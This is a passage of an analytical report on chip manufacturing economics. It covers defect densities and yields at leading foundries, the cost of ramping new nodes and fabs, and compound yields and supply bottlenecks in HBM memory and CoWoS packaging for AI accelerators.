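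Yields on test chips can be even more misleading. VectorShift's summary of TSMC's July 2026 results call gives a yield of about 90% for a 256-megabit memory chip at A14, a node TSMC is still developing. Companies use such chips to test a new process because they contain many copies of one small circuit. If this one measured 10 mm², a yield of 90% would imply a D0 of about 1.05, and almost no 800 mm² die would be free of defects. This is only a rough guide, because memory may fail more or less often than logic and test chips may have spares of their own. Still, a process can yield 90% on a test chip and be far from ready for large AI dies.

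*TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) reports a packaging yield of more than 98% for CoWoS. This figure excludes dies that failed before packaging, so it does not measure how many chips on a wafer work.

### How many defects current nodes have

The best public figures for TSMC's defect densities are several years old. The company reported 0.09 defects per cm² for N7 in 2019, three quarters after volume production began. According to Cutress, in August 2020 it put N5 at 0.10–0.11 and expected the density to fall below 0.10 the next quarter. At these densities, between 41% and 49% of 800 mm² dies would have no defects.

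Both nodes have probably improved since, but it is hard to say by how much. In 2025 Cerebras, which buys N5 wafers from TSMC, still gave a density of about 0.1 for the node. It qualified the figure with "reportedly," so it may have repeated the older one.

TSMC has published comparisons of N2 with earlier processes, but without absolute numbers. In April 2025 it showed a chart in which N2 had a lower defect density than N3, N5 and N7 two quarters before mass production, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density*. A year later it said that N2's yield was improving faster than N3's had, according to TechNode (2026). C.C. Wei has said that N2 entered volume production "with good yield" (quoted in SemiWiki). These statements are encouraging, but TSMC has an interest in presenting its newest process well, and they don't include enough information to calculate how many AI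 dies a wafer produces.

| Process | Latest figure or statement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC N7 | 0.09 defects per cm² (2019) | Company |
| TSMC N5 | 0.10–0.11 defects per cm² (2020) | Company |
| TSMC N5 | About 0.1 defects per cm² (2025) | Unconfirmed figure from a customer |
| TSMC N2 | Fewer defects than N3 at the same stage | Company, no absolute number |
| Intel 18A | 70% yield (2026) | Company, no die size or definition |
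| Intel 14A | Defects falling faster than planned (2026) | Company, no absolute number |
| Samsung 5 and 4 nm | Yield problems fixed | Unconfirmed report |

Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, said that with 14A, its next node, the company was reducing defects faster than it had since its 22 nm process in the early 2010s. Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected* points out that inspection machines have improved since then, so Intel may not be counting the same things as defects.

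*Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims* (Shilov, 2026) describes a claim in July that Intel had fixed a problem with 18A yields varying from one wafer to the next. Intel had not confirmed this. Such variation would fit the clustering models, in which an average can hide both very good and very bad wafers.

The yield of the newest AI chips is uncertain because current figures for N3 and N2 are unavailable. Bajarin estimates that "a meaningful share" of very large AI chips is lost before they are finished, but gives no percentage. That percentage matters more than it used to because TSMC expects its shipments of dies larger than 500 mm² to grow sixfold between 2022 and 2026 (Nenni, 2026, *Dr. Cliff Hou and the TSMC N2 Process Technology*).

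A yield can be high enough to supply customers but too low to make money. In October 2025, Zinsner said 18A yields were "adequate to address supply" but not yet high enough for the profit margins Intel wanted, according to Tom's Hardware. If a $30,000 wafer has room for 640 phone dies, each good die costs $52 at a yield of 90% and $94 at a yield of 50%. The chip is the same at either yield, so the manufacturer has to absorb the extra $42 or charge the customer more.

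## Why new processes and new sites start out inefficient

A new process has more defects than a mature one, and a new fab starts out partly empty. The ramp is the period in which a process or site goes from its first wafers to full volume and mature yield. Most of the yield improvement during the ramp comes from yield learning, in which engineers find out why dies fail and change the process to prevent it.

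### Learning and scale

Unit costs would fall during a ramp even if nobody learned anything, because filling the fab spreads its fixed costs over more wafers. Learning gets more good dies out of each wafer, or more wafers out of the same machines, and it can lower unit costs even if output doesn't grow.

The $30 billion fab from earlier has fixed costs of $12,000 per wafer at full load, plus $3,000 per wafer for materials and energy. In this example, it starts at 40% load with 0.3 defects per cm² and ends at full load with 0.1. The table uses the Poisson model to separate the effect of higher load from the effect of fewer defects.

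| | Cost per wafer | Cost per good phone die | Cost per good AI die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the ramp | $33,000 | $70 | $5,700 |
| Full fab, no learning | $15,000 | $32 | $2,600 |
| Learning, no extra volume | $33,000 | $57 | $1,150 |
| Both | $15,000 | $26 | $520 |

Filling the fab cuts the cost of either die by 55%. Learning cuts the cost of the phone die by 18% and that of the AI die by 80%, because large dies are more sensitive to defects. A company that designs large dies therefore has good reason to let others use a new process first. That is roughly what happened at N3. According to Chiam and colleagues, it mainly made chips for phones and PCs until 2026, when all the main families of AI accelerators began moving to it.

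### Three or four rounds a year

Engineers work on improving yield in rounds. The fab runs wafers, tests the dies and maps where they fail. Engineers examine some of the failed dies and check which machines the bad wafers went through, until they can trace the fault to a step. They change something, such as a temperature, a cleaning routine or a supplier, and run more wafers to see whether yield improves. The final test comes after the last step, so they have to wait for those wafers to go through the whole fab.

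With a cycle time of 15 weeks and two weeks for analysis, one round takes 17 weeks, and only three fit in a year. Even if the analysis took no time, there would be just 3.5. If each round removes a share f of the remaining defects, the defect density after n rounds is:

D(n) = D(0) × (1 − f)^n

Suppose each round removes 30%. Going from 0.5 defects per cm² to 0.1 then takes 4.5 rounds, or about a year and a half.

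To avoid waiting that long, fabs print test structures in the narrow gaps between dies. One example is a chain of thousands of metal-filled holes that conducts only if every hole is good. Engineers can measure the chain soon after the fab makes the layer that contains it, weeks before the wafer is finished. Fabs also run short loops, in which a wafer goes through only the steps under study. At Leachman's figure of 1 to 1.5 days per mask layer, a short loop of five layers takes about a week, but it can't reveal problems that appear only when later layers go on top.

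Experimental wafers can also skip the queues. If they take six weeks instead of 15, a round takes eight weeks, and the 4.5 rounds take about eight months. Fabs run many experiments in parallel, so a single round can remove many causes of defects. But engineers still have to wait for a result before they can design an experiment that depends on it.

Experiments to improve the process use machine time that could have gone to wafers for sale. *Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-Up* describes a trade-off in when to run them: chips sell for high prices early in a ramp, which makes experiments expensive, but early learning is worth more because the fab benefits from it for longer. Suppose a fab that makes 20,000 wafers a month uses 1,000 of them for experiments. At $30,000 a wafer, it gives up $180 million of sales in six months. If the experiments lead to 3% more good dies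 and the fab later makes 50,000 wafers a month, the gain is equivalent to 1,500 extra wafers, or $45 million, a month. At that rate, the fab recovers the lost sales in four months.

That calculation assumes the fab is sold out. A fab with spare capacity could get the extra dies by starting 1,500 more wafers at $3,000 each, so the improvement would save only $4.5 million a month. *The Economics of Yield-Driven Processes* argues more generally that yield matters most when capacity is short.

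### Why improvements are hard to see

Fabs usually test a change with a split lot. The fab divides a lot just before the step being changed, processes half the wafers the old way and half the new way, and puts them back together for the remaining steps. The difference in average yield between the two halves is the estimated effect of the change. But yields also vary from wafer to wafer for many other reasons, which can hide a real improvement.

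Bohn (1995), in *Noise and Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, used wafer-by-wafer yields from five plants to simulate the same experiment in each. In all but one plant, engineers would have had a more than 20% chance of overlooking a change that improved yield by 3%. Most improvements after a process's first year are between 0.5% and 3%.

Suppose the yields of wafers within a lot have a standard deviation s of 5 percentage points, and engineers compare 12 wafers with 13. The standard error of the difference is:

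s × √(1/12 + 1/13) = 2 percentage points

If a change really raises yield by one point, the new method will still look worse than the old one in 31% of 25-wafer tests. Testing 400 wafers reduces the standard error to half a point and the chance of this mistake to 2%. A fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month can easily include 400 in a test, but one that starts 1,000 would have to use 40% of its monthly output.

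Small yield improvements are now worth pursuing. Bohn estimated that one extra percentage point of yield was worth $250,000 to $2.5 million a year for a product with 25,000 wafers. For a fab that makes 600,000 N2 wafers a year, 1% more good dies is worth about $180 million.

### How much volume helps

Rare problems also appear sooner in large fabs. A fault that ruins one lot in a thousand occurs about twice a month in a fab that starts 2,000 lots a month, but only about once every two years in a fab that starts 40.

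Economists often describe learning by how much cost falls each time total past output doubles. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, estimate a rate of around 22% for foundries. By the usual convention, each doubling of experience then lowers cost by 22%. In their model, cost depends on experience H as follows:

cost = c₀ × H^γ

A rate of 22% gives γ a value of about −0.36. Experience, H, is a foundry's past output of the same technology, plus a fraction of its past output of other technologies and a fraction of other foundries' past output of the same technology. A foundry with four times another's experience has costs 61% (0.78²) as high, all else being equal.

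This estimate is a useful rough guide, but the data end in 2019, and the model infers costs from the prices foundries charge. It also treats all the foundries in a country as one company. The estimated effect of learning is much smaller if the model leaves out what foundries learn from producers abroad.

*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* found that yields improved because of deliberate work to raise them, rather than as a by-product of making more wafers. It also found that introducing a new process slows learning on existing ones, because engineers leave them to fix the new one. A foundry that brings up several fabs at once may therefore be short of experienced engineers even if it has plenty of machines.

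Some cases suggest that early learning can be very fast. Bohn cites a product whose overall yield rose 14-fold in two years, starting from the first prototypes. For a large die, a gain of that size requires only about a fourfold drop in defect density. Under the Poisson model, an 800 mm² die yields 45% at 0.1 defects per cm² and one-fourteenth of that at 0.43. TSMC's N7 reached 0.09 defects per cm² in its first year of volume production, which also shows that a good foundry can remove most of the defects early.

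It is less clear how much learning carries over from one node to the next. Irwin and Klenow (1994) found only weak carry-over between generations of memory chips, but Goldberg and colleagues found that foundries learn across technologies. TSMC's recent experience fits the second result better, since N2 had fewer defects than earlier nodes at the same stage despite its new kind of transistor.

### Good yield and a low margin at N2

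TechNode reports that TSMC planned to ramp five N2 fabs during 2026. The company has described the node's yield as good, but it expected the ramp to lower its gross margin by 3 to 4 percentage points in the second half of the year.

These statements are compatible because foundry customers usually pay by the wafer, so a defective die costs the customer money but has little direct effect on the foundry's margin. The margin depends mainly on the cost of each wafer, which is high while new fabs are still running below capacity.

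If a new node brings in a share s of revenue, it lowers the company's gross margin by:

dilution = s × (margin on everything else − margin on the new node)

N2 made up 8% of wafer revenue in the third quarter. If it diluted TSMC's overall margin by 3 to 4 points, its own margin would be 38–50 points below that of TSMC's other business, or roughly 20–32%. At $30,000 a wafer, that implies a production cost of $20,000–24,000. The example fab's costs fall in that range when it is 57–69% loaded, so partly filled fabs could explain all of N2's low margin. This check is rough because it uses an invented fab's costs and a forecast of the dilution.

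Part of the delay is cycle time, because depreciation on a new tool begins months before its first wafers reach customers. TSMC's inventory rose by seven days to 87 days in the second quarter of 2026, which TSMC attributed mainly to the N2 ramp. N2 revenue then roughly tripled in the third quarter to about $3.7 billion, equivalent to about 42,000 wafers a month at $30,000 each. Borecraft's blog post *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* estimates N2 capacity at about 90,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and mentions other estimates as high as 140,000.

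The dilution may continue after the process matures. 张 reports that TSMC expects the yearly capacity of N2 and its variants to more than double in 2027, which means many of the fabs will still be new.

### What went wrong with the first N3

N3 had a harder start. According to Chiam and colleagues, its first version, N3B, had yield problems and cost too much for the extra transistors it fitted on a chip. Most customers waited for N3E, a simpler version with fewer EUV layers. TSMC therefore fixed much of the trouble by simplifying the process rather than by removing the original version's defects one at a time.

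TSMC forecast that N3's gross margin would also take nearly four years to catch up with the company average. That average rose from 54% in 2023 to about 66%, so N3 could have passed the old average well before it caught up with the new one. In October 2025 TSMC said that the time a node takes to catch up had become a less useful guide for this reason, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. TSMC also expected N2 to be more profitable than N3 once the early margin dilution had passed.

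### Slower ramps at Intel and Samsung

Intel's 18A entered volume production at about the same time as N2. About a year later, Tan put 18A's yield at 70%. *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that manufacturing costs fell by 40% as well. If all of that saving came from yield, the number of good dies per wafer must have risen by two-thirds, for example from a yield of 42% to 70%. Fuller fabs and cheaper processing probably account for some of the saving, so the rise in yield may have been smaller.

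Intel's foundry division still lost $1.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its revenue was $6.7 billion, including sales to the rest of Intel (Xinhua, *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct*, 2026). The loss was 28% of revenue, compared with 37% in 2023. The division also pays for developing 14A, so the loss doesn't measure how efficiently it makes 18A wafers.

Intel may learn less from volume than TSMC. Borecraft puts the capacity of Intel's main 18A fab at no more than around 40,000 wafers a month. If TSMC's N2 runs at 90,000 and both companies sustain those rates for the same length of time, TSMC will build up 2.25 times as much experience. At a learning rate of 22%, that alone would make TSMC's costs 25% lower than Intel's. The real effect could be much smaller, because both capacity figures are uncertain and Intel can also learn from its suppliers.

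Samsung began 3 nm production in mid-2022, a few months before TSMC, with a transistor structure that TSMC adopted only at N2, but its foundry fabs have run well below capacity. Few customers will move a large chip to a process with poor yield, and without their orders the foundry has fewer wafers to learn from. Chiam and colleagues report that Samsung has won orders for two of Tesla's AI chips, but Tesla is also using TSMC for both. Samsung does not publish yields for its newest nodes, so it is hard to tell whether immature technology or a lack of customers is now the larger problem.

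### A known process in a new place

TSMC's first Arizona fab began volume production at the end of 2024 with N4, an improved version of N5 that the company already ran in Taiwan. TSMC said at the time that yields at the two sites were comparable. The Arizona fab therefore avoided the low early yields of a new process, but it has still been expensive.

TSMC (2025) reports that the cost of its overseas fabs, mainly in Arizona, reduced its gross margin by slightly more than one percentage point in the second quarter of 2025. 张 reports that TSMC expects overseas ramps to reduce the margin by nearly two points in 2026 and by three to four in the following years. On annual revenue of about $176 billion, two points is $3.5 billion of gross profit.

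The loss is large relative to the overseas fabs' small share of TSMC's business. If they bring in 5% of revenue, for example, a two-point dilution means their gross margin is 40 points below the rest of the company's. TSMC does not publish the actual share.

Some of this cost should disappear with time. Several neighbouring fabs in Taiwan can share staff, laboratories and suppliers that a single fab has to support alone, which is partly why TSMC plans a cluster in Arizona. Other costs, such as higher construction prices and wages, will not fall as engineers learn more about the process. TSMC doesn't separate the two kinds of cost in its forecasts. The 2026 figure is at the better end of the 2–3 points the company had forecast in January, which suggests some progress. The rise to 3–4 points comes from starting more American fabs, each with its own ramp.

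Moving a process is risky because no one knows everything that makes it work. Bohn counted about 1,000 control variables in the fabs of the 1990s and roughly as many environmental conditions, many of which interact. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing* found that some knowledge is lost in the move from development to manufacturing, and that fabs do better when they are close to the development site and use the same equipment. TSMC likewise reserves land in Taiwan for its newest nodes because production has to work closely with research and development.

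Another way to limit the risk is to copy everything. *The Copy Exactly Ramp-up Strategy* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2003) studies a policy, best known from Intel, of holding back process changes during the ramp. Even good changes can disrupt production until staff understand them. In the paper's model, the policy is optimal if staff start with little knowledge of the process, learning is difficult, demand grows steeply and the product has a short life. Managers of a new fab may therefore choose to run a slightly worse process for a while so that the fab ramps faster.

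### Advanced chips without EUV

SMIC, China's largest foundry, has a disadvantage that learning can only partly overcome. Export controls prevent ASML from selling it EUV scanners, so it has to print each of the finest layers in several exposures on older scanners, as other chipmakers did before EUV. For example, it can print every second or third line, etch the wafer, and then print the lines in between.

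The table below compares two versions of a hypothetical process with 60 mask layers. One version uses EUV for 12 of the layers, and the other needs four exposures on older scanners for each of those 12. We assume that each exposure adds 1.25 days in the fab, and that each exposure and the steps that follow it together add the same number of defects.

| | With EUV | Without EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Total exposures | 60 | 96 |
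| Exposures on older scanners | 48 | 96 |
| Cycle time | 75 days | 120 days |
| Defects per cm² | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Yield of phone die | 90% | 85% |
| Yield of AI die | 45% | 28% |
| Learning rounds per year, with two weeks of analysis | 4.1 | 2.7 |

A fab without EUV can make only half as many wafers with the same set of older scanners, because those scanners must also do the work of EUV. Its yield is lower too, so it gets about 31 good AI dies for every 100 at a fab with EUV, and 47 good phone dies for every 100. Its longer cycle time slows learning, so the gap in yield may close slowly.

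A process that uses repeated exposures can still have good yields. TSMC made its first version of N7 without EUV, and the defect density it reported for that node is as good as its early figures for N5. Repeated exposures become a bigger problem at later nodes, where more layers are too fine for a single exposure. SMIC does not publish the yields of its advanced processes, so its actual penalty could be larger or smaller than in this example.

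SMIC also has less access to what other companies have learned. Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. They see China's limited access to that technology as one reason it has struggled to reach the leading edge, even though its subsidies, adjusted for market size, are similar to those of other countries.

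### Do nodes die as soon as they mature?

Fabs make most of a node's wafers after it has matured, so inefficiency in early production is probably not a serious problem. Leading-edge production may always be inefficient, because by the time engineers have learned to run a node well, a newer one has replaced it as the leading edge.

Chipmakers produce few wafers on a new node in its first year. Suppose a node makes 40% of its full yearly volume in year one, at an average AI die yield of 20%, and then runs at full volume with a yield of 45%. Its average yield would be 41% if TSMC retired it after three years, and 44% if TSMC retired it after ten. Even over three years, the low first-year yield would therefore reduce the number of good dies by only about 9%, compared with a fully mature process using the same wafers.

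Nodes also keep earning revenue for much longer than three years. In the third quarter of 2026, six years after its launch, N5 brought in more than three times as much revenue as N2, and even 7 nm brought in slightly more than N2.

N3 will probably last even longer. In October, TSMC announced another N3 fab in Taiwan, in addition to the new ones it had already planned. 张 reports that it should start volume production in the first half of 2028. If TSMC runs that fab only until its tools are fully depreciated, it will still be making N3 wafers in 2033, more than ten years after the node's launch. Wei expects N2 to be larger and last longer than N3, and A14 to be larger and last longer than N2.

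TSMC also extends its nodes with improved versions that reuse much of what it has learned. A13, which the company plans for 2029, shrinks A14's features by 3% and keeps compatible design rules, so customers can move their designs over easily.

The argument is stronger for a customer that always wants the newest node, because it pays for immature production every time it moves, and the cost is highest for large dies. It is also stronger for a foundry like Samsung or Intel that may lose its customers to the next node before it has solved the problems of the current one. TSMC's startup costs for a new node are real but temporary, and the company spreads them over many years of mature production.

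## Losses and shortages in memory and packaging

A logic die that passes its tests still needs memory and a package before it can run an AI model.

The memory maker builds each HBM stack from dies of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. It thins the dies, stacks them on a base die that communicates with the processor, and connects the layers with vertical wires through the silicon. TSMC then uses CoWoS to join the finished stacks and the logic dies on one silicon base, which it mounts on a larger substrate.

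Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that packaging, final assembly and testing take about eight weeks. If packaging fails, the manufacturer discards the logic dies and memory along with the package, even if they all worked beforehand.

### Compound yield

When a product works only if several steps all succeed, its overall yield is the product of their separate yields. This is its compound yield:

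Y = Y₁ × Y₂ × … × Yₙ

The formula assumes that the steps fail independently. If each layer of a 12-layer HBM stack has a 99% chance of being sound and properly attached, the stack has a yield of 0.99¹², or 89%. A fault in the last layer wastes the eleven good ones below it.

A current accelerator needs several such stacks. TrendForce's *Micron Warns AI Memory Wall Worsens* (2026) describes a package with two processors and eight 12-layer stacks of HBM4, the newest generation. Memory makes up about 90% of the package's silicon area. That share is plausible because, if each die in a stack measures 11 by 11 millimetres, the 96 memory layers and eight base dies cover about 12,600 mm², nearly eight times the area of two 800 mm² logic dies.

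If nobody tested the stacks before packaging, the chance that all eight worked would be 0.89⁸, or 38%. If 67% of the logic dies are usable, as in the earlier example in which spare cores protect half of the die, the chance that both logic dies in a package are usable is 45%. With a 98% chance that packaging succeeds, only 17% of packages would work.

### Testing parts before joining them

Manufacturers avoid most of this loss by testing parts before assembly. A die that passes is called a known good die. The table shows how testing changes the result, assuming the tests catch every fault. The last two columns include the parts the tests reject.

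| Parts tested before packaging | Packages that work | HBM stacks per working package | Logic dies per working package |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 47.7 | 11.9 |
| Logic dies only | 37% | 21.4 | 8.0 |
| HBM stacks only | 44% | 20.5 | 4.5 |
| Both | 98% | 9.2 | 3.0 |

Testing does not repair the bad stacks and dies. It keeps them from ruining good ones.

Real tests miss some faults, and with this many parts even rare misses matter. If one in 500 memory dies that pass testing is faulty, about one package in six contains at least one faulty die. Memory makers therefore need to test the finished stack as well as the individual dies. Some faults appear only in use. TrendForce reports that Micron, citing data from Meta's training of Llama 3, attributed about 17% of unplanned interruptions to HBM failures.

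Packaging failures are expensive because they waste costly memory and logic dies. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives a forecast 2027 price for HBM4 of $3 to $5.50 per gigabit. At that price, the memory in a 288-gigabyte package would cost $6,900–12,700. Two 800 mm² N3 logic dies would add around $1,200 at the wafer prices and usable share used earlier. A 2% failure rate would then waste about $160–280 of parts for each package started, and a 10% rate would waste five times as much.

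TSMC's packaging yields have varied by more than that. Epoch AI assumes a yield of 95–99% for the established version of CoWoS. A newer version, which TSMC introduced for Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, had lower yields at first and needed a change to the masks in 2024.

### Why HBM uses so many wafers

HBM takes about three times as many wafers to make as the same number of bits of ordinary memory. Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) describes this as a 3-to-1 "trade ratio" with DDR5, the current standard for memory in PCs and servers.

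Part of the difference is area. The vertical wires and the very wide connection to the processor take up silicon that could otherwise store data. HBM also has lower yields, according to Naji, in *Total Recall*, and a failed stack wastes up to a dozen dies. These effects multiply:

wafer ratio = area per bit × (ordinary die yield / HBM die yield) / stack yield

Suppose an HBM die needs twice the area per bit of an ordinary memory die, 70% of HBM dies pass compared with 90% of ordinary ones, and 89% of HBM stacks work. HBM then needs 2 × (0.90 / 0.70) / 0.89, or about 2.9, times as much wafer area per usable bit. These inputs are invented, since memory makers don't publish theirs, but they show that the ratio can approach 3 without any single factor being very large.

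HBM4 is likely to raise the ratio. Its many additional data connections make the die larger, according to TrendForce's *HBM4 Raises the Bar on Manufacturing Complexity, Premium Expected to Exceed 30%* (2025). Customers also want it to run faster, and Chiam and colleagues report that memory makers have struggled to reach the required speed with acceptable yields. If the area per bit in the example rises from 2 to 2.4 times that of ordinary memory and the share of dies that pass falls to 65%, the ratio becomes 3.7.

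Forecasts differ on when the ratio will approach four. Chiam and colleagues expected this with HBM4 in 2026. According to TrendForce's *Micron Flags HBM4E as Start of Custom HBM Era* (2026), a Micron executive expects it only with the next generation, HBM4E, which Micron plans to ramp up in 2027.

HBM and DDR5 share fab capacity, so the ratio affects everyone who buys memory. If a company that makes only DDR5 moves a tenth of its wafers to HBM at a ratio of 3 to 1, it loses 10% of its bits and gains back 3.3%, so its total output falls by 6.7%.

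### What makes an input a bottleneck

A bottleneck is an input whose increase would raise output. If an accelerator needs two logic dies, eight HBM stacks and one package, then:

accelerators = the smallest of (logic dies / 2), (HBM stacks / 8) and (packages)

Suppose the industry can supply 2.4 million good logic dies, enough for 1.2 million accelerators; 8 million memory stacks, enough for 1 million; and 1.1 million packages, enough for 1.1 million. Memory is the bottleneck, so output is 1 million accelerators. Another 800,000 stacks would raise output to 1.1 million, but any more would add nothing unless packaging capacity also grew.

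Nobody can directly observe what would happen with more of one input, so analysts look for indirect signs of a bottleneck. Rising prices and sold-out suppliers suggest that an input might be one, while an input that sits idle is not.

### How Epoch AI traced the shortage

Epoch AI estimated the share of the world's CoWoS capacity, HBM and advanced logic that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. It started with the number of accelerators each company sold, inferred mostly from revenue. It added finished and partly built chips that were unsold, including those that US export controls had kept from sale, and shifted the figures eight to ten weeks earlier to reflect when the parts were used in production. It then used die sizes, memory capacities and estimated yields to calculate the number of wafers and the value of the HBM needed for those chips.

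Epoch AI estimated the total supply of logic wafers by dividing TSMC's revenue at 3 and 5 nm by estimated wafer prices and adding an allowance for other foundries. It took CoWoS capacity from industry reports and estimated the size of the HBM market from suppliers' revenue and market shares. It also varied the uncertain inputs in a simulation to see how much the results changed.

| Share used by the four designers | CoWoS | HBM, by value |
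|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| First quarter of 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 86% | 92% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 84% | 97% |

The four companies used only about 10% of advanced logic wafers in 2025. Another Epoch AI estimate, with different assumptions about timing, gives about 12%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) gives about 11% for 2024 and 2025.

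Epoch AI concludes that the main bottleneck moved from packaging to memory during 2025. TSMC raised its CoWoS packaging capacity from about 39,000 to 66,000 wafers a month that year. Meanwhile, the memory in each accelerator grew from 80 gigabytes in Nvidia's H100 to 288 in its B300. HBM would have been even scarcer if the United States had not restricted sales to China in December 2024. Chinese companies stocked up before the restrictions took effect, and Samsung alone shipped them an estimated 7 million stacks that month.

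A high share does not by itself show a bottleneck, because HBM and CoWoS have few uses outside AI and these four companies would buy most of the supply even in a balanced market. The change in share over time is more informative, and it fits suppliers' reports that they were sold out. The remaining 16% of CoWoS in late 2025 could have gone to other designers or stood idle, or it could be an error in the estimate. Epoch AI also warns that its figures for individual quarters are less reliable than those for whole years.

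The estimate of a small share for logic is more robust. If wafers cost a quarter more than Epoch AI assumes, TSMC sold a fifth fewer for the same revenue, and the designers' share rises only from 10% to 12.5%. Advanced logic fabs were busy too, but most of their output went into phones, PCs and other products. AI companies could get more wafers by outbidding those customers, but they could not get more HBM that way because they were already buying nearly all of it. Logic has since become a tighter constraint as accelerators move to N3.

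The four designers' spending on components more than doubled in a year.

| Component spending | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | $12.1 billion | $31.5 billion |
| CoWoS | $4.0 billion | $8.3 billion |
| Logic | $3.1 billion | $7.0 billion |
| Other parts | $2.8 billion | $5.3 billion |
| Total | $22.0 billion | $52.1 billion |

HBM accounted for almost two-thirds of the increase. Epoch AI puts HBM's share of component costs at 63% in the last quarter of 2025, or 54–73% if all the cost estimates are off in the least favourable directions. The most expensive input is not necessarily the one that limits production. In late 2024, packaging was the tightest constraint, although it made up less than a fifth of that year's component costs.

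### The memory shortage in 2026

The shortage has spread from HBM to all DRAM. The table combines TrendForce's estimates of DRAM revenue from *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (TrendForce, 2025), *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (I-Connect007), *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (Evertiq, 2026) and *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (Evertiq, 2026). The figure for the first quarter of 2026 is calculated from the second quarter's growth rate.

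| Quarter | World DRAM revenue |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $41 billion |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $54 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | about $97 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $155 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $193 billion |

Almost all of this growth came from prices. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites an estimate by the research firm Counterpoint that revenue rose by 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while shipments rose by about 4%. Average revenue per unit of memory therefore rose to about 4.5 times its earlier level. Because shipments grew so little despite this increase, producers are probably close to the capacity of their existing fabs.

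The price rise has also changed which memory is worth making. HBM needs three times as many wafers per bit as ordinary DRAM, so it has to sell for more than three times as much per bit to earn more from each wafer. Naji puts its usual price at three to four times that of ordinary DRAM. If a wafer can hold 300 units of ordinary memory at $1 each or 100 units of HBM at $3.50 each, it brings in $300 as ordinary memory and $350 as HBM. If the price of ordinary memory then doubles while a yearly contract fixes the HBM price, the wafer brings in $600 as ordinary memory and still $350 as HBM.

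TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (October 2025) forecast that DDR5 would become more profitable in 2026 than HBM3E, the generation before HBM4. By March 2026, Chiam and colleagues found that margins on ordinary DRAM were close to or above those on HBM. AI companies that want memory makers to switch more wafers to HBM therefore have to offer higher prices, and the switch makes ordinary memory scarcer.

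HBM remains sold out at the suppliers that have commented. By December 2025, Micron had agreed prices and volumes for its entire 2026 supply. According to S&P Global (2026), it was still fully allocated in June 2026, even though it was ramping HBM4 about twice as fast as an earlier product. Epoch AI reports that customers have offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and the EUV scanners to equip them.

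Memory prices are rising more slowly. TrendForce expects contract prices for ordinary DRAM to increase by 10–15% in the fourth quarter of 2026, and prices for all DRAM, including HBM, by 15–20%. Evertiq reports that long-term agreements cap the price of nearly half of all purchases, and that makers of phones and PCs can't absorb much higher prices. For 2027, TrendForce forecasts smaller increases each quarter, which would leave ordinary DRAM 8–31% more expensive at the end of the year than at the start.

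Memory can remain in short supply even as price growth slows. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who expect supply from the leading manufacturers to fall by 30–50% for two to three quarters. TrendForce, by contrast, expects shipments to grow in the fourth quarter as suppliers add capacity. An industry-wide drop of that size seems unlikely while fabs are full, so Han's sources may be describing deliveries to particular groups of customers.

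TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash storage will make up 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. It also expects their total capital spending to grow by 50% in 2027. These forecasts imply that spending on everything except memory will fall by about 9% that year, which is hard to reconcile with TSMC's expectation that demand for its chips will keep rising. The 68% estimate is therefore probably too high, unless memory prices force cloud companies to build less.

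### CoWoS keeps growing and stays tight

TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, so these figures are estimates and reported plans.

| Date | CoWoS wafers per month |
|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 | 120,000–140,000 |
| 2027 | At least 200,000 |
| End of 2028 | 260,000 |

The first three rows are the figures Epoch AI used. The 2026 range is from TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026), which reports another 50,000–60,000 wafers a month at outside packaging companies. The 2027 figure is from Chen (2026), *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, and the plan for 2028 is from 정 (2026), *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대*.

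Growth in wafers per month overstates growth in finished accelerators because packages are getting larger. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 18 square silicon bases with three times the area of the scanner's field, but only about 12 with five times the area. Making the same number of packages with the larger base would therefore take about 50% more wafer capacity.

In June, investors quoted by TrendForce expected the gap between demand and supply for TSMC's CoWoS packaging to shrink from about 20% to 10% by the end of 2026. A month later, TSMC's C.C. Wei still called capacity "extremely tight", according to Wang (2026) in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*. In October, TSMC was considering a price increase of up to 20%, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, but the company has not confirmed it.

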